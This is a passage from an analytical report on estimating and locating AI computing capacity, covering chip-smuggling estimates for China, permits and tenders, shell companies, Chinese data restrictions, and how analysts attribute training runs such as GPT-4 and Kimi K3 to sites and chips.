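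The estimate of diverted chips starts from a list of indictments and press investigations, which together allege that about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents, were diverted or went missing. Two cases make up almost 90% of the H100-equivalents. American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of servers, or about 141,000 H100-equivalents, and the missing Megaspeed chips account for another 111,000.

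Epoch AI reduces these figures because some allegations may be false and some chips may not have arrived. It then scales them up to account for undetected smuggling. Its central guess is that investigators have detected about 25% of the total, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%).

A rough calculation shows how much depends on that guess. Suppose that three-quarters of the Supermicro chips, half of the Megaspeed chips and all the others reached China, and that 80% of the reporting is accurate. That gives about 153,000 H100-equivalents:

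- if investigators detected 25% of the smuggling, the total is about 610,000
- if they detected 10%, it is about 1.5 million
- if they detected 80%, it is about 190,000

Epoch AI's full model gives a median of 530,000 and an interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Nearly all of that range comes from the detection rate alone, which is not based on any evidence about chips.

Epoch AI estimated the market inside China by multiplying the number of sellers by the number of chips each sells in a year. The Wall Street Journal and the New York Times had each found between 70 and 100 distributors in 2024. Epoch AI assumed 38 to 150 sellers for that year and 20 to 200 for 2025, with each selling mostly between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. It then raised the total to cover buyers who smuggle chips for themselves. This gives a median of 700,000 chips and an even wider interval, from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

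Epoch AI combined the two estimates by averaging random draws from each, with more weight on the diversion estimate. The bottom of the combined interval, 290,000, is higher than the bottom of either estimate because very low draws from both rarely coincide. The true uncertainty is probably wider than the published interval because the two estimates are not independent. Several cases appear in both lists, and much of the evidence for both comes from the same few newspapers.

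Other estimates are in the same range. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, estimated the number of chips smuggled in 2024, based partly on a search of three Chinese online marketplaces that found 132 listings for controlled chips. Sellers' claimed stock implied about 100,000 H100s, though CNAS called the data patchy and likely unreliable. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, extended CNAS's estimate to 2025.

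| Period | Source | Chips smuggled (90% interval) | H100-equivalents (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | CNAS | 136,000 (17,000 to 772,000) | 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) |
| 2024 | Epoch AI | 169,000 (66,000 to 440,000) | 159,000 (64,000 to 419,000) |
| 2025 | ChinaTalk | 216,000 (123,000 to 388,000) | 312,000 (176,000 to 565,000) |
| 2025 | Epoch AI | 280,000 (110,000 to 751,000) | 480,000 (189,000 to 1.29 million) |

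The agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent, because Zakaria built on the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed parts of the CNAS method. They disagree mainly about which chips were smuggled. Epoch AI thinks that about half of those smuggled in 2025 were newer models such as the B200, each of which adds more computing power to the total.

Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate of over 450,000 chips smuggled in 2024 and 2025. This is close to Epoch AI's count of 466,000 chips and may be the same estimate. The 660,000 figure is not directly comparable because it uses a different unit.

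Prosecutors have proved much less smuggling than any of these totals. In the Supermicro indictment, they explicitly allege that $510 million of servers reached China, about a fifth of the $2.5 billion in the case, though they also allege that most of the rest went there. Most of the cases on Epoch AI's list are allegations that no court has tested. Epoch AI still considers it almost certain that the true total exceeds 300,000 H100-equivalents, because the list includes only detected smuggling.

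### China's official totals and "dark compute"

China also makes its own AI chips, and chips that never cross a border do not appear in customs data. Huawei's 910C chips fill most of Horinger, and Cottier and Bye estimate that the company had also sold 600,000 of the older 910B by the end of March 2026. Analysts have to estimate production of these chips, and Epoch AI assigns them all to Chinese customers.

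China's government publishes a national total for computing capacity that analysts can compare with their own estimates. In June 2025 the industry ministry counted 788 quintillion 16-bit operations a second of "intelligent computing". An H100 performs about 989 trillion such operations a second, half its 8-bit speed, so the official total equals roughly 800,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates 1.12 million for the end of that year without smuggled chips and about 1.8 million with them. Six months of growth could explain much of the difference, and it is unclear whether the ministry's count includes smuggled chips. The official total does not suggest that China has many times more computing capacity than analysts estimate.

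Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports an estimate, based on customs records and domestic production, that about 10% of the AI computing capacity sold worldwide since 2022 has ended up in China. Adding the smuggled chips to the table of owners puts China's share at about 9%.

Some reports in 2026 claimed that China's "dark compute", the capacity missing from public lists, was 6,000 times what the lists contain. That ratio reflects how incomplete the lists are. If China had 1.8 million H100-equivalents, a list 6,000 times smaller would contain only 300. Huawei's Horinger campus alone has about 81,000, and Cottier and Bye name two other Chinese sites, at Bayin Ulanqab and Wuhu, that probably match or slightly exceed it. Together the three would hold at least 240,000, or about a seventh of China's total at the end of 2025.

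Mismatched units could explain part of the ratio. Supercomputer rankings such as the TOP500 measure speed in 64-bit arithmetic, which scientists need for simulations. An H100 does about 34 trillion 64-bit operations a second, but 29 times as many 16-bit operations. Dividing a 16-bit national total by a 64-bit list would therefore give a ratio of 29 even if the list included every computer. The remaining factor of about 200 would come from machines that the list leaves out. Chinese operators have largely stopped submitting their machines to the TOP500, and companies in any country rarely submit commercial AI data centres.

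### Owners without addresses

Data on chip ownership and trade seldom show which building the chips are in. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* does not cover where chips are located, and it assigns rented chips to the cloud company that owns them, so OpenAI and Anthropic barely appear. In shipment records, the receiver may be a trading company, as in the Shreya case, and its address may be an office.

The accounts are more useful when analysts already know the site. Epoch AI estimates that Oracle bought just over 500,000 H100-equivalents from Nvidia in the first three quarters of 2025. It separately estimates that OpenAI's campus in Abilene, where Oracle owns the chips, had about 250,000 by September. The site estimate is believable because Oracle had bought enough chips to fill the campus. The accounts don't show where the other half of Oracle's chips went.

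## Permits, tenders and company filings

The chips Oracle bought that analysts cannot locate are presumably in buildings, and someone had to apply for permission to build and power each one. Unlike sales figures, these applications connect a company to an address. Epoch AI counts permits among the most reliable sources on a site's future, because companies file them before there is much for a satellite to photograph.

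### What the paperwork contains

A large American data centre normally needs an air permit, even if it takes all its power from the grid, because its backup diesel generators pollute the air when they run. The permit application lists the number of generators and the capacity of each. Operators often install enough to run the whole site at its peak, so analysts can use the total capacity to estimate the site's power. For example, if an application listed 60 generators of 2.5 MW each, an analyst would guess that the site needed about 150 MW.

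Backup generator capacity is becoming a less reliable guide to a data centre's peak power demand. It is sometimes far below that peak, and Epoch AI finds this increasingly true of the largest AI data centres. An analyst who relied on it would underestimate the power demand of the sites that matter most for frontier training.

Besides generator counts, permit applications often include blueprints, the address, the facility's owner and the number of buildings planned.

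| Document | What an analyst can learn | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Air permit | Number and size of generators and gas turbines | Backup power may not match the site's demand |
| Building permits and land-use maps | Number and position of buildings | Plans change |
| Water permit | Flow through cooling towers, and so the heat they can remove | Little use for air-cooled sites |
| Tax agreement | The developer and the terms it accepted | The developer may not be the user |
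| Grid application | Megawatts requested | Often no name, and many projects never go ahead |
| Investment approval (China) | Planned servers, chips and budget | Intent only |
| Tender or award notice | Equipment, quantity, price and sometimes the supplier | No proof of delivery |
| Company accounts | Chips, power and spending | Often totals for the company, not the site |

Analysts learn the most from these documents by combining them. Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio consists of weatherproof tents, rented halls and Meta's ordinary buildings, so no single formula works for estimating its capacity. According to 404 Media, Epoch AI combined land-use maps, gas-turbine permits and images of the cooling equipment to make its estimate.

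Permits could also support a search, at least in the United States. Few buildings other than data centres need dozens of large diesel generators, so a list of every permit application for that many generators in a state would contain far fewer false alarms than a scan of the state's roofs. Many local governments put permits in online databases, but others put nothing online. Epoch AI mostly searches these databases for sites it has already heard of. A search would also miss any company that installed equipment before applying, as xAI did with its turbines in Memphis.

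Even a genuine permit describes only a plan. Epoch AI has seen schedules slip and sites shrink or grow after approval, and an old permit does not show these changes. Analysts can use permits to learn what is planned for bare land, then use satellite images to correct that information once building starts.

### Six estimates for one building

OpenAI's campus at Abilene, Texas, shows how analysts reconcile documents with images. Crusoe, the developer, gave the campus's power capacity and number of chips in its 2024 impact report. Images show the substations, the chillers around the buildings and a group of gas turbines. Epoch AI used evidence like this to make six estimates, from 139 to 190 MW per building, and chose 147 MW.

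That figure is well below the middle of the range, so Epoch AI did not just average the six estimates. It generally trusts estimates based on a known number of chips more than those based on cooling equipment. A developer may also install more substation or turbine capacity than its buildings use. If 147 MW is right, the lowest estimate was 5% too low and the highest 29% too high.

The choice between 147 MW and 190 MW of facility power noticeably changes the estimated number of chips. With a peak PUE of 1.4, 147 MW of facility power is 105 MW of IT power. SpaceX's figures for Colossus 2 imply about 2.2 kilowatts of IT power per GB200 processor, so a building filled with the same chips would hold about 48,000 of them. With 190 MW, it would hold about 62,000.

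The six sources are also not all independent of one another. Crusoe's published power figure and analysts' estimate from its chip count both depend on Crusoe being accurate. The estimate from cooling equipment is a better check because Crusoe had no part in it.

### Shell companies and secret tenants

Crusoe was willing to publish its figures, but many developers prefer to stay anonymous until they have the land, the power and the tax breaks. They can apply through a shell company, give the project a code name for use in public meetings, and ask local officials to sign non-disclosure agreements that forbid them to name the developer.

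In 2018, the city of Midlothian, Texas, approved more than $10 million in tax breaks for a data centre proposed by Sharka LLC, a shell company used by Google. The city did not disclose that Sharka was Google until two months after the vote, the Washington Post reported in 2019.

Filing permits under a little-known company's name hides a data center's owner much better than it hides the building. An air permit in the name of Sharka LLC, a company Google has used, would still list an address and a generator count, so an analyst could confirm that the site exists and estimate its size. But searching permits for "Google" would not turn it up.

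The owner's name often appears in another document. For the Goodnight site in Texas, Epoch AI used a tax agreement with Crusoe. Mortenson, a construction company, publicly discussed its work on Hyperion, Meta's site in Richland Parish, Louisiana. The design of the buildings can also help. In Madison County, the analysts recognised Amazon's data halls. Companies that rent space leave fewer traces, because they may not have to apply for anything.

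### Chips for the desert

Some Chinese local governments publish their approvals of investment projects, which can include details that an American permit would not, such as the model of chip a company hopes to buy. In July 2025, Bloomberg's *China wants to use 115,000 banned Nvidia chips* used such approvals, along with tenders and company filings, to identify about three dozen planned data centres in China's western deserts, in which companies intended to install more than 115,000 Nvidia chips.

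Local governments in Xinjiang and neighbouring Qinghai approved 39 data centre projects in the last quarter of 2024, according to The Asia Business Daily's *China Secures 115,000 Nvidia AI Chips to Build Data Centers*. The companies said they wanted H100 and H200 chips. The United States requires a licence to sell either chip to China and had not granted one. Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* reports that about 70% of the capacity, or some 80,500 chips, was to go to one compound in Yiwu County, Xinjiang. The energy company Nyocor planned 625 servers with about 5,000 H100s, including 250 servers in the first phase.

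This was much closer to a search than anything analysts have done with satellite images. People familiar with American investigations of chip smuggling told Bloomberg that they had not known about the construction in Xinjiang. However, the sites' owners had reported them to local governments, and the same method would not find a project that a government approved in secret.

Bloomberg's reporters then went to Yiwu and confirmed that construction was under way on the edge of the Gobi Desert. A large solar power tower stood nearby to supply electricity. They learned little about the inside of the buildings because the eight data-centre operators they approached for interviews ignored them, refused, or agreed and then cancelled. RCR Wireless' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs* reports that by June 2025 at least seven of the 39 projects were under construction or had won contracts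 to provide AI computing. Up to 32 others might have existed only on paper.

The documents did not show that the chips had arrived or explain how the companies would get them. Bloomberg found no evidence that China had obtained 115,000 restricted chips or could do so, or that smaller numbers had gone to centralised sites. The word "Secures" in the Asia Business Daily's headline contradicts the article beneath it, which correctly reports the lack of evidence.

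The reported spending also casts doubt on the planned number of chips. An employee of one of the largest investors in Yiwu said the company would spend about 5 billion yuan (roughly $700 million) in 2025 and 2026. At $34,000 per chip, the price implied by the Indian shipments to Russia, that would buy about 20,000 chips, a quarter of the number planned for the compound. Other investors could have supplied the rest, but smuggled chips could also have cost more.

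Two former Biden administration officials told Bloomberg that there were about 25,000 banned Nvidia chips in all of China. Later estimates of smuggling are many times higher, which weakens the objection that China had too few chips for the plans. Even so, if the chips are spread among thousands of buyers, they would not fill a single compound.

Analysts could use satellite images to check the scale of the plan. At 1,400 watts each, 80,500 H100s would need about 113 MW of IT power and large banks of cooling equipment. A roof half-empty of cooling equipment would suggest that the project had shrunk. A full roof would not prove that the chips were Nvidia's, because Huawei's chips also need cooling.

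Later documents show that the ambition lasted, but not whether anyone fulfilled it. For its December 2025 article *How Chinese entities are already using Nvidia's powerful H200 AI chips*, Reuters reviewed more than 100 tenders and academic papers. One project in Urumqi, the capital of Xinjiang, called for more than 8,000 H200s, 12,000 gaming chips and 4,500 servers with Huawei's 910C, for a total of 20,000 petaflops (a petaflop is a million billion operations a second). These figures are hard to reconcile, because if each Huawei server held eight chips, those servers alone would provide about 27,000 petaflops in the 16-bit arithmetic that China's industry ministry uses.

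A smaller plan in Hubei province is more believable. A company there told regulators it would install 128 H200 servers for the telecoms company China Unicom by March 2026, at a cost of 307 million yuan. With eight chips per server, the whole project would cost about $42,000 per chip, which is reasonable once networking and other equipment are included.

Chinese officials' statements about finished capacity also need care. Xinjiang's government has claimed 24,000 petaflops at one data centre, which Tom's Hardware equates with 12,000 H100s. That conversion holds for 8-bit arithmetic. If the government was counting in 16-bit, as the ministry does, the claim would equal about 24,000 H100s. China Daily's *Riding AI boom, NW China emerges as key computing hub* (2026) describes a working cluster in Hami, the part of Xinjiang that includes Yiwu, with hundreds of servers in a 200-square-metre room.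 Even by the account of China Daily, which is state media, the cluster is far smaller than the 10,000 or so servers planned for the Yiwu compound.

### What the Chinese military buys in public

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), publish notices of many of their purchases. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, has studied these notices since 2021. Its first large study used 343 contracts that the PLA and state-owned defence companies awarded between April and November 2020.

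McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, assembled 2,857 award notices from 2023 and 2024. They used keyword searches and language models to find notices related to AI, used the models to extract the winners and prices, and checked a sample by hand. They found 1,560 winning organisations and looked more closely at the 338 that had won at least two contracts. State-owned companies and research institutions with defence ties were 11 of the top 15, but nearly three-quarters of the 338 were companies that did not describe themselves as state-owned.

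The study is good evidence about who supplies the PLA but weak evidence about computing. Its definition of AI covers drones, virtual reality and logistics software as well as language models. The 2,090 notices with prices total $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000, which would buy seven or eight advanced chips with their share of a server. McFaul and colleagues acknowledge that the data omit classified purchases and a set of contracts from early 2023. The number of notices between May and December rose from 1,039 in 2023 to 1,249 in 2024, but the PLA may have published more of its purchases instead of making more.

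Requests for bids show what a unit wants before anyone has agreed to supply it. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines more than 9,000 of them from the same two years. Most had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, and none was for a major weapons system. There were about three requests for every award notice in the earlier study. The two sets do not match one to one, but the gap is a reason not to count requests as purchases.

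Some military tenders name restricted chips. McFaul and Bresnick, in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, describe a PLA laboratory that asked for sixteen H100s in May 2025 to run two Chinese language models. They found hundreds of requests for American AI hardware but could not estimate how much the PLA uses. They also believe that commercial companies, not the government, build China's most capable models. If so, military tenders are a poor place to look for frontier training, though they do reveal military demand.

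Other collections of documents contain larger purchases, though none close to a frontier cluster. WireScreen's *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026) covers more than 3,800 military and government records from 2019 to 2025, of which over 540 name a chip model. The largest contract was about $55 million for a cluster of 474 servers at the National University of Defense Technology. At $34,000 per chip, that would buy about 1,600 advanced chips, or fewer than four per server, so many of the servers probably contained older chips or none. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) found 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, in university and research institute contracts between July 2025 and January 2026.

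Nvidia responded to WireScreen's findings by saying that advanced AI systems usually need at least 100,000 chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military has been acquiring Nvidia chips even post Washington export controls*. Nvidia has an obvious interest in playing down the findings, and a military can do a lot with a few hundred chips, but the company is right about the scale needed for frontier training.

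### From a tender to a delivery

A tender award is stronger evidence than a request. Reuters' 2024 investigation, *China acquired US-restricted Nvidia AI chips*, counted only tenders with an announced winner. Chinese law requires state buyers to check that a supplier can deliver before announcing the winner, so an award means that somebody at least claimed to have the chips. An award doesn't prove delivery, though, and WireScreen's records include failed tenders and supplier shortages.

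Searching for chip names also misses some purchases. Some military units asked for Nvidia chips inside servers from approved Chinese brands, so that the transaction looked like a domestic purchase. C4ADS found restricted chips included in large orders for many unrelated products. Some suppliers were shell companies, including firms that switched from food trading to chip distribution the day they rebranded. Live in the Future, a secondary source, describes a university that asked for Nvidia's weaker, permitted H20 but specified performance that only a better chip could reach. An analyst has to read the technical requirements to notice this.

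Buyers who rent computing leave even less evidence. A branch of the PLA signed a 20-million-yuan agreement for chip time with Paratera, a commercial computing company. The military's work runs in someone else's data centre, so no tender for chips appears. Private companies generally don't have to publish tenders, so the main Chinese AI developers may barely appear in tender records.

### Counting China's AI data centres

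Analysts can also use documents to compile national lists. *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025), a report by the intelligence company Strider and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank, is often the source for a count of more than 250 Chinese AI data centres. That number comes from an analyst at a consultancy tied to China's industry ministry, and covers centres that were complete or under construction by mid-2024. The executive summary describes them more loosely, as centres that China had built or announced.

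Strider's own count was 207 sites, with 106 operating and 101 only announced. Each site had to have a Chinese owner and a public announcement before March 2025. Chinese sources had to describe it as an "intelligence computing center" or "supercomputing center", and authoritative ones had to connect it with deep learning, machine learning or similar work. Two of the sites are outside China, one in Jakarta and one in Pasig in the Philippines.

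The list depends on labels, so it could include a modest city computing centre and leave out a private company's cluster with a plainer name. Most of the sites are probably small. Strider found capacity figures for 184 of them, totalling more than 750 exaflops. If that is 16-bit arithmetic, the average is about 4,100 H100-equivalents, or around 6 MW of IT power with Nvidia chips. That is below the 10 MW at which Clymer's image classifier proved reliable. Documents therefore helped Strider find sites that a satellite search might well have missed, but few that could train a frontier model.

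The total is close to the 788 exaflops the ministry reported for June 2025. But Strider's figure includes centres that had not opened, so the two numbers cover different things and their agreement is only a weak check.

### Records that foreigners can no longer open

Since 2022, China has made much of this material harder to reach from abroad. New data rules took effect on 1 September 2022. IAPP's *Leading Chinese financial data provider restricts offshore access* notes that Wind, China's largest financial data company, told customers at the end of that year that it would limit what foreign users could see. Reuters' *China's top financial data provider restricts offshore access due to new rules* (2023) reported that the blocked information included companies' shareholders and ultimate controllers, which analysts need to trace a shell company to its owner.

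In April 2023 the company database Qichacha began asking users for a Chinese phone number. The China Project's *Cut off from China's data and info, overseas academics, analysts get crafty* (2023) notes that this made it hard to check American government reports that had relied on Qichacha. Around the same time, The Wall Street Journal's *China Locks Information on the Country Inside a Black Box* reported restrictions on foreign access to procurement documents, patents and academic journals. The Journal found that Beijing was reacting partly to American think tanks' research on cooperation between Chinese companies and the military, according to McFall's *China clamps down on access to public data* (2023).

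Foreign analysts can still get some Chinese records. South China Morning Post's *Chinese corporate data provider Qichacha to launch overseas platform after Beijing approval* reported plans for an approved foreign version of the company's platform, starting with business customers in Singapore and Hong Kong. Bloomberg, WireScreen and C4ADS all obtained Chinese documents from 2025, well after the restrictions began. Commercial companies still sell Chinese registry data, so an institute that can pay for it can do more than a student relying on free websites. But the trend toward tighter access has not reversed. *China's Reverse Firewall* (Li, June 2026) reported that several government websites could not be reached from many places abroad, though its outlet, California Insider, is strongly critical of Beijing.

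Outsiders' ability to check the findings has declined more than analysts' ability to make them. After its 2021 study, CSET published the raw data on all 343 contracts in *Raw Data Used in the Production of Harnessed Lightning*. Its 2026 study quotes from some of its 9,000 requests but cites none of them, because the documents are sensitive and no longer online, so anyone who wants to check a quotation has to write to CSET.

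## Who is training what inside a building

An analyst who has a building's permits, its cooling capacity and a good guess at its chips still has to work out who uses the chips and for what. Even a hall full of the newest chips is often used for something other than training a frontier model.

### Most AI chips do other work

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing five leading developers used at the end of 2025, including what they rented. OpenAI used the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta Superintelligence Labs 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.62 million. The total, 6.1 million, was about 30% of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents in the world then. The other 70% served smaller developers, cloud customers and the big companies' other products.

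The five developers also use their computing for much more than training. In 2025 OpenAI split its computing about evenly between research and inference, which means running finished models for users. Epoch AI estimated that in 2024 most of OpenAI's research computing went to experiments and the rest to the final training runs of its models. If that still held in 2025, final runs took less than a quarter of OpenAI's capacity. If the other four companies were similar, the five companies' final runs occupied under 8% of the world's AI chips. The newest and largest sites are surely more likely than average to host a final run, but an analyst who knows only that a site is an AI data centre should not assume that it trains frontier models.

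A site's use can also change while its buildings and substation stay the same. SpaceX now rents part of its data-centre capacity to Anthropic and Google, so a label such as "trains xAI's models" could now be wrong.

Epoch AI's catalogue marks some of its attributions as guesses, such as listing the user of Google's Omaha site as "Google DeepMind (speculative)". The guess is reasonable because Google owns both the chips and DeepMind. But Google also uses its chips for other products and rents them to customers, including Anthropic, and outsiders cannot see how it divides them. For the same reason, Epoch AI's 90% interval for DeepMind's total computing power is wide, from 1 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents.

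Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* names Anthropic as the user of the Indiana site without any such warning, because Anthropic and Amazon announced the arrangement, called Project Rainier. In October 2025 the head of Amazon's cloud business said in an interview that about 500,000 of the company's Trainium2 chips were running in Indiana. Epoch AI judged that this was consistent with its own estimate that seven buildings had been operating since June, so the two sources supported each other.

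Even this unusually good attribution is incomplete. The entry does not show how the chips are split between training and inference, or which version of Claude, Anthropic's model, they were used for. In late December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that New Carlisle had 471,000 H100-equivalents, about 40% of its estimate for all of Anthropic, so Anthropic could have trained a model there or somewhere else.

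### How the public learned where OpenAI trained GPT-4

In 2020 Microsoft announced that it had built a supercomputer for OpenAI with 10,000 graphics processors, the kind of chip used for AI. It declined to tell the Associated Press where the machine was. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. In late May, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, disclosed that the company had built the supercomputer in Iowa, exclusively for OpenAI to train what became GPT-4. Microsoft's *How a small city in Iowa became an epicenter for advancing AI* names the city as West Des Moines.

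The Associated Press then looked at the local records and, that September, reported that Microsoft's data centres in the city took about 11.5 million gallons of water in July 2022, the last full month of training, or about 6% of all the water used in the district (O'Brien and Fingerhut, 2023, *A.I. tools fueled a 34% spike in Microsoft's water consumption*).

The water figures were evidence of the data centres' local impact, and they showed heavy cooling at the time of the training run. Without Smith's speech, though, an analyst could not have distinguished the run from other cloud computing in a hot month. The figures cover all of Microsoft's data centres in West Des Moines, where it had operated since 2012, and the company drew cooling water only when the outside temperature passed 29.3°C.

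It is also unclear whether OpenAI did all of the training in Iowa. Smith's account suggests so, but O'Brien and Fingerhut write that the companies went there for "at least some of that work". Patel and Nishball's estimate of 20,000 chips for GPT-4 is twice the number Microsoft announced in 2020. Microsoft may have enlarged the machine, or OpenAI may also have used chips elsewhere.

### DeepSeek's job advertisements

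Chinese developers have said much less about their sites, and most of what outsiders know comes from officials, leaks and recruitment pages. In February 2026 a senior American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its next model on Blackwell chips. Blackwell is the Nvidia generation after Hopper, which includes the H100, and the United States bars its sale to China. According to Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026), the official thought the chips were probably at DeepSeek's data centre in Inner Mongolia but would not say how the US government knew.

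Public evidence for the location followed in April, when DeepSeek advertised senior jobs in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia, with salaries of up to 30,000 yuan ($4,400) a month (CnTechPost, *DeepSeek plans Inner Mongolia data center ahead of new AI model launch*, 2026). The advertisement changed the mind of at least one analyst, Xu, who had assumed that the company's data centres were mainly in Hangzhou or Beijing (*Why is DeepSeek Hiring in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia?*, 2026). By August, DeepSeek was also seeking electrical, cooling and civil engineers, with Ulanqab again among the locations, according to Yicai's *DeepSeek, Other Chinese Tech Firms Show Signs of Expanding Into AI Infrastructure*.

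Job advertisements are good evidence of location because applicants need to know where they would work. They narrowed DeepSeek's presence to one city, which helps anyone buying satellite images decide where to look. They are poor evidence about training because an advertisement for someone to build or run a data centre does not name the chips inside, and a job opening in April cannot show where DeepSeek trained the V4 models it released that month.

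### Four accounts of one training run

Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, came close to the best American models. Reports about the chips behind it soon multiplied:

- In July the White House science director, Michael Kratsios, wrote that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell chip, and had used others in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". Stan (2026), in *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*, quotes the post.
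- A week later, Tom's Hardware's *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* (2026) relayed a report that the chips belonged to two Chinese firms. Neither had enough, so Moonshot linked eight-chip servers across their data centres.
- At the end of July Bloomberg reported that Moonshot was using about 20,000 Hopper chips from the cloud business of Alibaba, one of its investors. The Next Web describes K3 as trained on them and notes that their physical location is unclear. Alibaba told Reuters that the claim that it had supplied H200s was "completely groundless", according to Rooprai.
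- In November Bloomberg described financing documents for 32 servers with Nvidia's B300, another Blackwell chip, in Qingyang in western China. Stan (2026), in *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*, adds that Moonshot disputes the documents and denies having any business with the servers' owner.

The Qingyang documents are the most specific, naming a city, a bank, a price of 432 million yuan ($64.8 million) and an owner whose website describes it as a drone distributor. They are also the least relevant to K3, because Moonshot supposedly signed the deal in August, after releasing the model, and 32 servers would hold only 256 chips. The records stopped mentioning Moonshot after Bloomberg asked for comment, so anyone checking the story now depends on the copies Bloomberg saw.

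The model itself can also provide evidence. Moonshot publishes K3's weights, the model's numerical parameters, for anyone to download. Before training, a developer sets a model's weights to random numbers, whose pattern depends partly on how many processor cores the chip has. Traces of that pattern survive training. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* describes a search through about 6 trillion combinations of starting settings for those that reproduce the traces. The method correctly identified the hardware for all 24 models whose developers had named it.

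K3 matched the GB200 or GB300, which have 152 cores, and not the B200 or B300, which have 148. This result fits Kratsios's claim about GB300s. It fits the story about eight-chip servers less well, because those servers normally contain the B200 or B300. But the match identifies only the chips on which Moonshot created the starting weights. The company probably trained on the same chips, though it could have used Alibaba's Hopper chips for experiments or later stages. The weights contain no information about location, so the GB300s could have been in Thailand, China or both.

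The same study estimates that K3's final training run needed 2,000 to 3,000 Blackwell chips for two to three months, with a possible range of 1,000 to 8,000. At 2.2 kilowatts of IT power per chip, the figure implied by SpaceX's filing, 2,000 to 3,000 chips would use about 4 to 7 MW. Clymer's image classifier recognised every data centre in its sample above 10 MW, but this run would have needed less than that. A company's experiments need much more computing than its final run, but they don't have to happen in the same place.

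### Renting chips in another country

Moonshot's supposed use of Thai data centres would be one case of a wider practice. According to a Financial Times report quoted by Wccftech, the Chinese company Tencent was renting a large part of the Japanese company Datasection's 15,000 Blackwell chips through a third party, in contracts worth more than $1.2 billion. An analyst could have found Datasection's buildings and correctly identified the owner of the chips without learning about Tencent, whose name came from people familiar with the deal.

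When developers rent chips, findings about who is using a data centre can also go out of date quickly. Moonshot scrapped a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre after the United States announced a rule restricting Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. Neither the deal nor its cancellation would have changed how the building looked from outside.

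The owner of a rented site knows far more about its use than any outsider. Cloud companies bill their customers and monitor network traffic, so they can usually tell who is using thousands of chips at once, though not necessarily what for. Open-source analysts learn this only when somebody leaks it or the companies advertise the partnership.

### One model, several sites

A developer can train one model at several sites at once, but communication between the sites is difficult because the groups of chips normally combine their adjustments to the model every couple of seconds. For a model with 1.8 trillion parameters, the size that Patel and Nishball give for GPT-4, one set of adjustments at 16 bits each comes to about 29 trillion bits. A connection of 5 gigabits per second, like those in Douillard's experiment, would take over an hour and a half to send it. A dedicated link of 10 terabits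 per second would take about three seconds.

Developers can therefore install far more fibre or have their sites communicate less often. DiLoCo, the family of methods behind Douillard's experiment, lets each site make many adjustments to the model on its own before the sites merge their results, though this makes training somewhat less efficient. Reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores, is easier to spread out because many sites can generate attempts with little contact between them.

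Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* reports that Google DeepMind trained its first Gemini model at multiple data centres, though the number of sites and the distances between them are unclear. Transformer also quotes Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis as saying that Microsoft had signed fibre deals worth more than $10 billion to connect its data centres, and that Microsoft and OpenAI seemed to have worked out how to train across several. Semafor reports that Moonshot combined capacity from several cloud providers for K3. Companies are therefore already training leading models across multiple sites, but nobody outside the companies knows how common this is or how much of a run each site does.

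Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz told Transformer that this need not defeat monitoring, because only around a dozen companies own enough chips, governments can track what those companies buy, and cloud companies can report large customers. They also argue that the fibre between secret sites would require conspicuous construction. This is a good argument for governments that can compel companies to answer, but it helps an open-source analyst less. Douillard's experiment used ordinary connections, and if K3 really needed only a few thousand chips, each site could have been small. An analyst who found one might reasonably mistake it for a minor cloud facility.

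### Reading silence

In early 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov, then serving in the air force, looked through foreign journals in a university library in Voronezh to see how other physicists had responded to his discovery, with Konstantin Petrzhak, that uranium nuclei sometimes split spontaneously. He found no response, and he noticed that the leading American and British authors on nuclear fission had stopped publishing on the subject. He concluded that the work had become secret, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb programme.

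Flyorov was right, and Soviet spies in Britain had already reported much the same. His inference worked because fission research was a small field whose members had published freely until about 1940, and then its best-known researchers stopped publishing at about the same time. He could infer that a project existed, but not where it was. The laboratory at Los Alamos did not open until 1943.

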